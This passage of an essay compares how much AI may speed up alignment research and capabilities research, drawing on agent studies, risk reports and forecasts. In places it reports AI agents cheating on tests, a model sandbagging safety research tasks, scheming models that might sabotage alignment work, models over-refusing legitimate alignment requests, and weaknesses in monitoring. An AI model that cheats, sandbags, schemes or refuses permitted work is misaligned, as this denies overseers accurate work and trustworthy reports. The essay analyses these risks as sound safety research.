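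The variety of tests seems to have been essential, since the result did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark. The 48 hours do not include the time people spent choosing the benchmarks and checking them extensively before the agents started.

The August study also bears on Soares's claim that alignment researchers don't stack, meaning that extra people add little because each goes in a new direction. In one test on sycophancy, agents that could read one another's results closed 23.3 percent of the gap, compared with 17.1 percent for agents that could not. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference may be chance. But it makes sense that work would add up better on a problem with a score, because everyone can see from a leaderboard which direction is ahead, a guide that most human alignment researchers lack.

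### Were the agents better than people?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

In the most striking comparison, on deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20 percent. These averages exaggerate the difference because each agent run counts only its best method out of roughly 150, while the human figure averages good ideas with bad ones. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was about 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human proposal closed around 70 percent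 of the gap.

The comparison was also unfair to the people. They submitted an idea for somebody else to implement and never saw the result or got to improve it, while the agents could fix whatever went wrong and try again. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also favours the agents, because luck probably raised the top score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

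Even taken at face value, the comparison is weak evidence about speed. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, and the people had up to eight hours to produce theirs, though the agents' hours included writing the code and training the models. The agents' larger advantages were that they could work for two days without a break and cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher. A company could afford to put agents on all ten failures at once, which would shorten the total calendar time even if each failure took as long as before.

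Human ideas did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. In April, though, giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point had helped a lot. Without those starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the human researchers. The August agents used a newer model and worked on better-studied problems, which may explain the difference.

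But the August agents still relied heavily on human insight from published papers. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Without the literature review, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4 percent, again in single runs. These agents are good at improving an approach people have already found. The results are weaker evidence about problems for which nobody has published a promising approach.

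Some agents tried to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4 percent). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because the agents were also Claude and the checker may share their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, since this model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

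### Can a weaker model align a stronger one?

Companies would like to use a model they trust to align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures together, and the rules excluded any solution that made Opus 4.8 better at noticing when it was being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

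In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its usual procedure.

This is the most impressive result in either study because it concerns the kind of model people use. However, Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the early Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That early version had also already learned from some alignment-related data.

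The comparison of 65 with 72 probably overstates Sonnet 5's success too, because it selected its solution using Petri, the same tool that produced the final score. Anthropic's usual training also has to prepare a model for every situation its users might create, including many that involve none of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The 60-hour result is good evidence that AI can quickly fix failures that a company knows how to measure, but it does not mean that Anthropic could now do months of alignment work in a few days.

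### The bottleneck moves to the tests

In both studies, Anthropic gave the agents problems that could be graded by outcome, and it automatically scored every method they tried. AI does best on such work. METR (2026) reported in June that where progress is easy to verify, agents at AI companies complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks.

Anthropic chose the April problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and writes that most alignment problems are not "nearly as neat". The August failures had public benchmarks, but other failures have none for an agent to optimise, either because they are new or because they were so minor in weaker models that nobody measured them.

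Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the key bottleneck in alignment research. A good evaluation has to give agents a score they can raise only by making the model better behaved, which is difficult because the agents are so good at finding other ways to raise it.

Stages of research that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Suppose a project used to take twelve months: three to design tests for a failure, six to find a method that reduced it and three to convince others that the method worked. If agents cut the six months to a week, that stage would go about 26 times as fast, but the whole project would still take a little over six months, so it would be less than twice as fast.

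Agents may eventually help with the tests too. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let researchers train AI systems to judge work that can't be scored automatically, such as research plans. The agents also keep complete records of their failed attempts, which young fields usually lack.

### Is the model safe enough?

AI has so far helped least with reaching agreement. In August, the same month Claude agents were reducing ten failures in small models, Anthropic had to argue that its own most capable models were safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case on misalignment on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. To be convinced, a reader has to accept a chain of such judgments that no benchmark score can settle.

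Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating because of the cybersecurity incidents, and that its staff were already heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

METR published its review of this part of the report on October 20, nearly ten weeks after the report came out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect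 a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. With more access, they might have found better evidence or more problems. Still, their reasoning gives reason to doubt that automated research will settle the matter. Any confidence based on models' limited capability disappears as models improve. Their doubt concerns failures that the tests would miss, so it would remain however quickly agents reduced the failures that the tests catch.

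METR (2026) had already raised this doubt in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It more or less accepted the report's conclusion but not the argument for it, and questioned how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, because models may notice that they are being tested. Anthropic's August report still lists this among its limitations. In May, METR accepted another of Anthropic's conclusions, that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate and relied partly on its own tests.

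AI has begun to take part in these judgments. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review could help catch errors of reasoning, but it would be odd to rely on it much, since the question is whether models like Claude are trustworthy.

### Nobody has measured the overall speedup

No study seems to have measured how much alignment research as a whole has sped up. Chen and colleagues write that whether automation accelerates progress towards aligned AI is "hard to measure". For capabilities research, METR could estimate a doubling at Anthropic partly because an index of test scores showed the trend over several years. Alignment research has no such index. Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work would be a poor substitute, since people judge this badly.

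*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, November 2026) proposes a large benchmark of how well AI systems do safety research, which would fill part of the gap. The benchmark does not exist yet. Researchers have built smaller ones for particular skills, such as AuditBench, which covers auditing models for hidden problems, and AI companies already buy or build safety research tasks for internal use. But frmsaul knows of no large, popular benchmark for the whole field, whereas several already measure how well AI can improve AI.

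With a shared benchmark, researchers could learn which tasks they can safely hand to which model, and companies might compete on safety research as they do on programming. The benchmark could also reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently disclosed that it had caught its model GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks. If models do this often, they will contribute less to alignment research than they could, and measurements will underestimate what they can contribute.

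The benchmark would have to consist of tasks with a score, so it would leave out much of what limits the field. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and that some questions are hard to quantify, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. The score would also measure ability rather than pace. To estimate a speedup, somebody would have to record how long alignment projects take, from the first question to a method that a developer relies on, and compare that with how long they took before researchers had AI help.

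## Will alignment research speed up as much as capabilities research?

Nobody has measured how much AI has sped up alignment research as a whole, so a comparison with capabilities research has to start from the kind of work each field involves. In the forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner scored both fields on how well AI suits them. Wehner forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times as fast before it does the same for most areas of safety research. Safety research is slightly wider than alignment and includes testing models for dangerous abilities. Wehner gives no dates, but expects roughly the same order for any speedup from 2 to 30 times.

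### Ten areas and seven factors

Wehner picked five areas from each field and scored each area from 1 to 10. A higher score means AI should speed up the area more easily.

| Area | Field | What its researchers do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | Build software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks | 7.35 |
| Training efficiency | Capabilities | Make models cheaper to train and run | 7.09 |
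| Data generation | Capabilities | Create and select training data | 6.22 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | Train a model further to make it more useful | 6.21 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Safety | Test whether a model could help cause serious harm | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | Stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | Study a model's internal parts to learn how it works | 5.53 |
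| Pre-training | Capabilities | Improve the first and largest stage of training | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | Help people judge work they could not judge alone | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | Study goals and intelligence in the abstract | 4.04 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21.

Each score is a weighted average of marks on seven factors. Wehner skimmed papers from each area, read AI-written reports about its daily work, and marked it from 1 to 10 on every factor. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also gave marks. Wehner's marks count for five-eighths of the final mark and the AI systems' for three-eighths. Wehner also chose the weights, spent about a week on the exercise, and asks readers to take its conclusions lightly.

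The next table shows the average marks for each field. The last column shows each factor's share of the 1.24-point lead, which is the difference between the fields' averages multiplied by the factor's weight and divided by 8.6, the sum of the weights.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
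| Little need for more computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Plenty of papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |

### How firm is the result?

The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out. Capabilities research gains 1.18 points from its clearer feedback and loses 1.05 because it needs more computing power. Almost 90 percent of its lead therefore comes from the other five factors. Wehner names feedback as the main reason for the forecast, and it does have the largest effect of any factor. But capabilities research would still lead, by less than a tenth of a point, without the points from feedback.

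The result is more sensitive to the weight on computing power. Before dividing by the sum of the weights, capabilities research leads by 19.72 points on the other six factors combined, while safety research leads by 3.62 points for each unit of weight on computing power. The fields draw level when

3.62 × weight = 19.72, or weight ≈ 5.4.

Computing power would then make up 47 percent of the total weight, up from 29 percent. That is a large change, but someone who thinks a chip shortage is the main limit on AI progress could defend it.

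The averages also weight all areas equally. Pre-training scored only slightly above the average for safety research, so the two fields would score nearly the same if most future progress in capabilities had to come from better pre-training.

Another weakness of a weighted average is that a good mark on one factor can make up for a bad mark on another. Bottlenecks don't work that way, as Amdahl's law shows. A harsher method would score each area by the lower of its marks for feedback and computing power. Capabilities research would still lead, by 4.5 to 3.4, but pre-training would fall below every safety area except alignment theory.

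The order of the fields therefore stays the same under most reasonable changes to the method. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how to convert these scores into speedups. A score of 6.45 does not mean that a field will go 24 percent faster than one with a score of 5.21.

### Three grades of research

Capabilities research gets better feedback than alignment research, partly because more of its results are numbers. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three categories by how people check it.

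Research is easiest to check when the goal is to raise or lower a number, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. Ordinary experimental science is harder to check because scientists also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. But they can test an interpretation with another experiment, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. Conceptual research is the hardest to check because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's standard example is philosophy, where people still disagree about centuries-old questions.

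Capabilities research falls mostly into the first two grades, while alignment research includes all three. Some alignment research aims to raise a score, and AI agents have already done well at this work, as Chen and colleagues showed with ten measurable failures. Much of the rest is experimental. The conceptual part includes working out how a model might become dangerous, planning a strategy and arguing that a system is safe.

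Carlsmith's conceptual grade includes a new theory only if nobody can test its predictions before having to rely on the theory. General relativity was a conceptual advance, but it counts as experimental science under this definition because astronomers could check its predictions. Much of the deep thinking that alignment needs may be testable in the same way.

Alignment researchers disagree about how much conceptual work they need. Some think nothing else matters, and others think it is largely irrelevant. Carlsmith expects to need a good deal of it to make superintelligence safe, but is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher mainly through experiments. If he is right, the conceptual work, which AI helps with least, does not have to come before building that researcher.

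### Tests that nobody can safely run

AI companies can ultimately check their capabilities research against revenue. If customers pay more for the new model, the research probably worked. If an idea fails, the company loses some money and tries again.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute, explains why alignment research may lack the kind of feedback available to capabilities research. Feedback can be direct, safe or both. A company training an AI system to make money could let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and finally run a business. Each step gives more direct feedback but carries more risk, though the company could survive a failure at any of them.

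Researchers could directly test whether a superintelligent system is aligned by deploying it and seeing what it does, but if it is misaligned, they may not get a second attempt. They therefore have to use safer substitutes, such as tests on weaker models or expert review. AI agents that learn to satisfy reviewers may become better only at producing research that looks convincing.

How much this matters depends on how much each new model differs from the one before. If models improve in small steps, researchers can learn a lot about the next model from the current one, and they may catch mistakes while they can still correct them. A sudden jump in ability would make tests of earlier models much less informative. A reader of the note pointed out that companies have so far released models in frequent, fairly small steps, but nobody can be sure that will continue.

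### Errors that reviewers miss

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, develops the argument in more detail. It defines a fuzzy task as one without clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can see whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to write down exactly how they can tell. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research contains more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research, and that many of them are hard to supervise.

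One such task is deciding how much a test on a small, safe model reveals about a large, dangerous one. Another is combining many pieces of evidence into a single judgment about risk. Suppose a company starts out thinking it as likely as not that its new model is scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Ten papers by AI agents then each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a one-in-ten chance that the theory is wrong and the papers worthless. The probability is then

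0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how ten correct papers can support a conclusion that is badly wrong.

People make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Their mistake did little harm in the decades it lasted, but a company that relies on a mistaken safety assessment might release a dangerous model before anybody finds the error.

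Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make errors that are harder to catch than human ones. Training an agent on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would let the model being tested recognize the test. Some current models cheat openly when they are stuck. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time.

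The argument is more about reliability than speed, but it affects any estimate of speed. If AI agents produce ten times as many alignment papers and a hidden error undermines half of them, the field has sped up by at most a factor of five, and by less if researchers build on the flawed papers. Nobody has yet measured how often reviewers miss serious errors in AI-written alignment research, or whether they miss more than in human work. Until somebody does, the argument is only a moderate reason to expect alignment to fall behind.

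### Who will make the effort?

AI rarely automates a kind of work well until engineers have built suitable tools, collected examples and fixed whatever goes wrong. Carlsmith warns that alignment research may not get enough of this work, and that such a young field has few experts who can give feedback. Companies have a commercial reason to automate capabilities research first.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper on automating alignment research, argues that institutions matter more than model ability. It criticises the idea that companies could do most alignment work in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI is good enough. A smarter model will not give an organisation the capacity to direct and use that work if the organisation has not already built it. This is a strong argument against waiting, but companies can act on it, and some have started. Africa (2026),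 in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reports that one group at Anthropic was spending millions more on computing power for safety research.

A scheming AI system would have a reason to do alignment research badly, because good alignment research might expose it or change its goals, but little reason to hold back capabilities research. In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that models were scheming. GPT-6 Astra reportedly sandbagged on safety research tasks. This does not prove that the model had a hidden goal, but such behaviour would slow alignment research more than capabilities research. Models can also slow alignment research without scheming. Africa notes that Claude refuses too many legitimate requests for help with it.

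Rohin Shah, who has worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, argued in a comment on Wehner's post that a forecast should treat scheming as two separate possibilities. Alignment may keep pace with capabilities if the AI systems that do the research are not scheming, but capabilities research will probably speed up first if they are. Wehner agreed that a better forecast would do this, but replied that removing the factor would not change the order. That is correct, since the lead only falls from 1.24 to 0.94. But the factor's weight of 0.4 averages the two possibilities and describes neither well, and it is far too low if AI systems are sabotaging alignment research.

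Researchers might still get useful work from an AI system they do not trust. Carlsmith suggests giving it only tasks whose results people can check thoroughly, and using those results to detect or prevent scheming in later systems. This would work better for experiments than for conceptual research, and Carlsmith regards it as a dangerous last resort.

### Alignment needs fewer chips

The best reason to expect alignment research to keep up is that it depends more on labour and less on computing power than capabilities research does. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply the labour in capabilities research by 900. The researchers expected that limited computing power for experiments would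 probably still hold progress back.

Alignment researchers often need much less computing power than capabilities researchers. Chen and colleagues' agents needed only one chip to test a method, and alignment theorists need hardly any computing power.

By a rough calculation, alignment research could keep up with capabilities research on less help from AI if it depends more on labour. In Greenblatt's formula for capabilities research, labour has a weight of 0.55, so multiplying labour by ten makes the field 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times as fast. If labour had a weight of 0.8 in alignment research, a figure invented for this example, the same tenfold gain would make that field 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3 times as fast. To match the 3.5-fold speedup, alignment researchers would need AI to multiply their labour by a little under five, about half the gain in capabilities research.

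The advantage could shrink. Carlsmith points out that if ordinary pre-training turned out to produce scheming models, researchers would have to experiment with pre-training itself, which takes enormous amounts of computing power. AI agents also need computing power, so an alignment team with plenty of ideas but a small computing budget could not run many of them.

### Will capabilities become harder to measure?

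Shah's other objection to the forecast is that capabilities researchers may lose some of their good feedback. To improve a model, they usually have to measure how capable it is. Measuring is quick when the hardest tasks it can do take minutes, but much slower when they take a week. Companies would then have to speed up the tests or find a quicker substitute, while much alignment research could still use short tasks.

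Shah excludes two of Wehner's five capabilities areas from this objection: efficiency, where researchers try to cut a model's cost while keeping its ability the same, and pre-training, where they can measure how well a model predicts text. For the other three areas, the objection is plausible but probably not decisive by itself. Even if their marks for feedback fell to 1, the lowest possible, capabilities research would still lead by 0.2 points. If scheming were also dropped from the calculation, safety research would lead by 0.15 points. Reversing the forecast therefore requires both of Shah's objections, with feedback in all three areas given the lowest mark.

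Alignment research also has tests that take a long time. Shah accepts that the most natural test of an AI system's motives is to wait until it has enough power to take over and see whether it does. Researchers could never run that test, so they have always used shorter substitutes, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt the quality of those substitutes.

Ben West, another reader, suggested a factor that the scores leave out, which is whether an area can use large amounts of mediocre work. A hundred mediocre ideas for pre-training are nearly worthless, but researchers in AI control can learn from a hundred clumsy examples of an AI system hiding malicious code. Wehner agreed, and thought this would favour AI control, data generation and perhaps tests for dangerous capabilities. Since the factor favours some areas of both alignment and capabilities research, its effect on the overall order is unclear.

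Another reader objected that the forecast treats capabilities research as needing little taste or creativity. All five areas involve improving the present kind of language model, rather than inventing a new approach, as happened with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Wehner conceded that the forecast would be much less relevant if progress came to depend on a new approach. Capabilities researchers would then face the same shortage of insight as alignment researchers.

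### Help from the rest of science

Many people besides alignment researchers need AI systems to do work that is hard to check. A company that asks an AI system for a plan to build a more capable model may get one that flatters its managers' mistaken ideas. A biologist who asks for a promising approach to cancer can't find out quickly whether the answer is any good. Carlsmith argues that businesses will spend heavily on making AI trustworthy in such cases, and that alignment researchers can use what those businesses learn. The same problems should also slow the automation of capabilities research.

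Methods from other sciences could arrive too late to help alignment research. A company might automate capabilities research, where feedback is good, well before anybody has solved these problems for biology or physics. The methods may also be too weak. A drug company can tolerate an AI system that is wrong fairly often if trials catch its mistakes, but alignment researchers need more reliable judgments on the questions they cannot test.

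### Engineering first, judgment later

Much alignment work is ordinary engineering, which AI should speed up as much as it does in capabilities research. Africa divides the field's work into four kinds: running a specified experiment, exploring an open technical problem, turning a vague worry into a precise question, and deciding which research is worth doing. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all of the specified work within 6 to 12 months. Africa expected AI to make researchers perhaps twice as productive at turning worries into precise questions, with no sudden improvement for 18 months. Deciding what is worth doing would probably be the last kind of work AI takes over.

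Africa thinks that precise questions are now the main bottleneck. Of five research agendas that Africa's team was considering, three explicitly lacked them. Even so, the forecast leaves room for a large overall speedup. Suppose that a project used to spend half its time on specified experiments and half on finding the right question. If AI makes the experiments almost instant and the search twice as fast, the whole project goes nearly

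1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 2) = 4 times as fast.

If finding the question used to take 90 percent of the time, research becomes only about 2.2 times faster. Nobody has measured this share for alignment research, and it probably varies widely between areas. Interpretability researchers run many experiments, while alignment theorists may spend nearly all their time finding the question.

Faster experiments can also help with the harder work of checking conceptual arguments. Researchers could use AI agents to test many ways of doing this, such as having two AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge, on questions whose answers are already known. Carlsmith bases much of the case for optimism on such tests. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that a method that works on those questions may not work on the ones that matter, and nobody can check directly whether it does.

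Over the next few years, AI will probably speed up measurable alignment work about as much as capabilities research, and perhaps more where labour is the main constraint. It will probably do less to speed up the judgments a company needs to make before it can rely on a much more capable model. Capabilities research therefore seems somewhat more likely than alignment research as a whole to get the larger speedup, but the evidence is too weak for a confident forecast.

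### How researchers could find out

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. It recommends that companies use three of them to compare safety research with capabilities research.

The simplest way to find out is to test AI systems on both alignment and capabilities research tasks and see where they improve faster. Most existing tests cover software engineering, so companies would first need something like the safety research benchmark that frmsaul proposed. Even then, AI systems may do well on tidy test problems long before they can manage a real project.

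A more informative method is to give the same tasks to people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. Chan and colleagues warn that this is expensive because it requires skilled researchers, and that the results depend on the choice of participants and tasks.

Companies could also survey their staff and compare the answers from safety and capabilities teams. People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up, but the ratio between the two groups' estimates is still accurate if both exaggerate by the same factor. If safety researchers report a threefold gain and capabilities researchers a fourfold one, and both exaggerate by a factor of two, the true gains are 1.5 and 2, which have the same ratio. The ratio would be wrong if one group exaggerated more than the other, which is quite possible, since capabilities researchers can check their impressions against rising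 scores. Anthropic already polls its research staff, so publishing the answers by team would take little extra work.

None of the three methods measures progress in alignment itself. Chan and colleagues measure capabilities progress directly, by how much less computing power a model needs each year to reach the same score, but they offer no equivalent measure for alignment. The institute says in its note on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that "as fast as" has no exact meaning here, because nobody can convert units of progress in one field into units of progress in the other.

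Researchers could test the harder kind of judgment on finished projects. Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing projects whose results appeared after the AI system's training data ends, so that the system does not know the outcomes. Researchers could then give the system notes from halfway through each project and ask what the evidence showed and what to do next. Running the test on both alignment and capabilities projects would show whether AI judgment is worse in alignment. If the systems did equally well on both, the main argument for expecting alignment to lag would be much weaker.

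## If both speed up equally, does alignment's position change?

If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research by the same factor, alignment matures sooner, but the dangerous systems it has to be ready for also arrive sooner. Alignment is then mostly no better off than before.

Suppose that dangerous capabilities are 10 research-years away and that alignment needs 30. Both numbers are invented. The share of the alignment work that researchers have finished when the danger arrives is

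(10 ÷ capabilities speedup) × alignment speedup ÷ 30.

| Capabilities speedup | Alignment speedup | Danger arrives after | Alignment work done by then | Alignment finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 33% | 30 years |
| 2 | 2 | 5 years | 33% | 15 years |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5 years | 58% | 8.6 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5 years | 25% | 20 years |

Only the ratio of the two speedups affects the share of alignment work done when the danger arrives. In the last row, alignment matures in 20 years instead of 30, but researchers have done only a quarter of the work when the danger arrives, less than if nobody had used AI. To finish in time, alignment research would need three times the speedup of capabilities research.

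The speedups also have to come at the same time. If capabilities research doubles its pace now and alignment research doubles its pace three years later, the danger still arrives after five years. By then alignment researchers have done 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 research-years, or 23 percent. Wehner forecasts this kind of delay, with AI speeding up most capabilities research first.

A third of the work may provide much more than a third of the protection if it includes the simplest ways to catch a misbehaving model. It may provide almost none if it consists of unfinished pieces of the long serial chunks of work that Soares described.

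### Laws and institutions take calendar time

Equal speedups leave alignment worse off if part of its work takes as long with AI as without it. Suppose that 10 of the 30 years are spent reaching agreement and building institutions. Legislatures have to pass laws, regulators have to hire and train staff, and rival companies have to settle on a standard. AI does not speed up this work, which goes on alongside the other 20 years of research.

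| Speedup of both fields | Danger arrives after | Research done | Institution-building done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 of 20 research-years | 10 of 10 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 10 of 20 research-years | 5 of 10 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 10 of 20 research-years | 1 of 10 years |

The research is half done in every case. The institutions are ready without any speedup, but have barely started if both fields go ten times as fast.

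Outside review has the same problem on a smaller scale. METR took about ten weeks to publish its review of Anthropic's August risk report. If capabilities research were ten times as fast, it would make almost two years of progress at the current pace in that time, and the review would describe models that Anthropic had long since replaced.

AI might speed up some of this work too, by helping negotiators find terms that both sides prefer or by inspecting a rival's computers without revealing trade secrets. But a new law also has to wait for votes, elections and court cases, and better AI would not shorten those waits much.

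People can start building institutions before the research is ready. If the tenfold speedup came only after four years at the old pace, the remaining six research-years of capabilities work would take 0.6 years. People would then have had 4.6 years to build the institutions instead of one, though the research would still be only half done.

### When a shortage of chips helps alignment

The same researcher uplift can speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, because capabilities research depends more on computing power. With the weights on labour used earlier (0.55 for capabilities and an invented 0.8 for alignment), a tenfold uplift makes capabilities research 3.5 times as fast and alignment research 6.3 times as fast. The danger then arrives after 2.8 years, and by that time researchers have done about 59 percent of the original 30 research-years of alignment work, instead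 of 33 percent.

The advantage shrinks if companies also buy more chips. If both fields also had three times as much computing power, the share would fall to 45 percent. With ten times as much, both fields would go ten times as fast and the share would return to 33 percent. A shortage of chips therefore helps alignment only while researcher uplift grows faster than the supply of computing power.

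Even the 59 percent has a drawback, because if part of the work takes a fixed amount of calendar time, only 2.8 years are available for its 10 years of institution-building.

### The cost of safety changes as AI advances

The example treats danger as arriving on one day and requiring all 30 research-years of alignment work at once. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a "safety tax" that rises and then falls. The tax is how much developers have to invest in safety for a system of a given power to be safe.

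Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low for early systems that are about as capable as people. Such a system would struggle to build an independent base of power or secretly run a rival AI laboratory, and its developers could watch for attempts to influence their research. The tax is highest for mildly or moderately superintelligent systems, which could do far more harm before anyone fully understood how to align them. It then falls because those systems will have helped work out general alignment methods, and developers may learn to build AI whose ordinary way of thinking is safe and needs little supervision.

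Capabilities research is most likely to pull ahead of alignment research during the period when falling behind would do the most harm. In that period, AI may be superhuman at research with clear scores and still poor at research without them, which would favor capabilities. Before then, people still limit how fast anyone can automate a new kind of work. Afterwards, AI should be able to automate almost any research, so the balance depends mainly on where people direct it.

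In the running example, suppose the first dangerous systems, 10 research-years away, need only 10 research-years of alignment work, but systems 13 research-years away need 25. If both fields speed up equally, alignment is just ready for the first systems. Three research-years later, it has completed only 13 of the 25 research-years of work needed for the later systems. A developer that can pause for only a limited time should therefore save most of that time for the second stage, if it can tell when that stage has come.

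Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture, and the fall in cost is its least certain part. One reader gave a superintelligence only a 30 to 40 percent chance of avoiding catastrophic philosophical mistakes by default, even if it tried to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment mostly needs the more modest skill of reasoning well about questions that have factual answers but that nobody can yet test. That is a fair distinction, but AI is currently weak at this kind of question.

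### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can pause capabilities research and put its AI systems to work on alignment. Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much research this could produce.

Finnveden imagined a cautious group of developers that keeps its lead until going further would be too dangerous, then stops. Its best model took a quarter of the world's AI chips, as of early 2023, a year to train. The same chips could then run enough copies to write about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Finnveden assumed that 100 tokens are worth one second of a human researcher's time, and that the model writes them in ten parallel streams at 50 tokens per second each. Ten streams together produce 500 tokens per second, or five seconds of research. They also run for 24 hours a day, while a person works for eight:

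speed = 5 × 3 = 15 times a human researcher

number of researchers = 20 million ÷ 500 = 40,000.

Finnveden's published figure is 15,000 researchers working for 15 months for every month of lead, which seems to leave out the longer working day. The difference hardly matters, because Finnveden more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens. A model trained over four months with a thousand times as much computing power could supply about a hundred times as many researchers.

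A lead of six months would make a large difference in the running example, but only if AI labour is as fast as Finnveden supposed. Researchers have done 10 of the 30 research-years when the developer stops. If alignment research then goes 15 times as fast, they do another 7.5 research-years during the lead and reach 58 percent of the total. If it goes only twice as fast, they do one more and reach 37 percent. The true speedup could be well below 15, because 15 is how fast the AI systems think, and they will have to wait for some experiments to finish.

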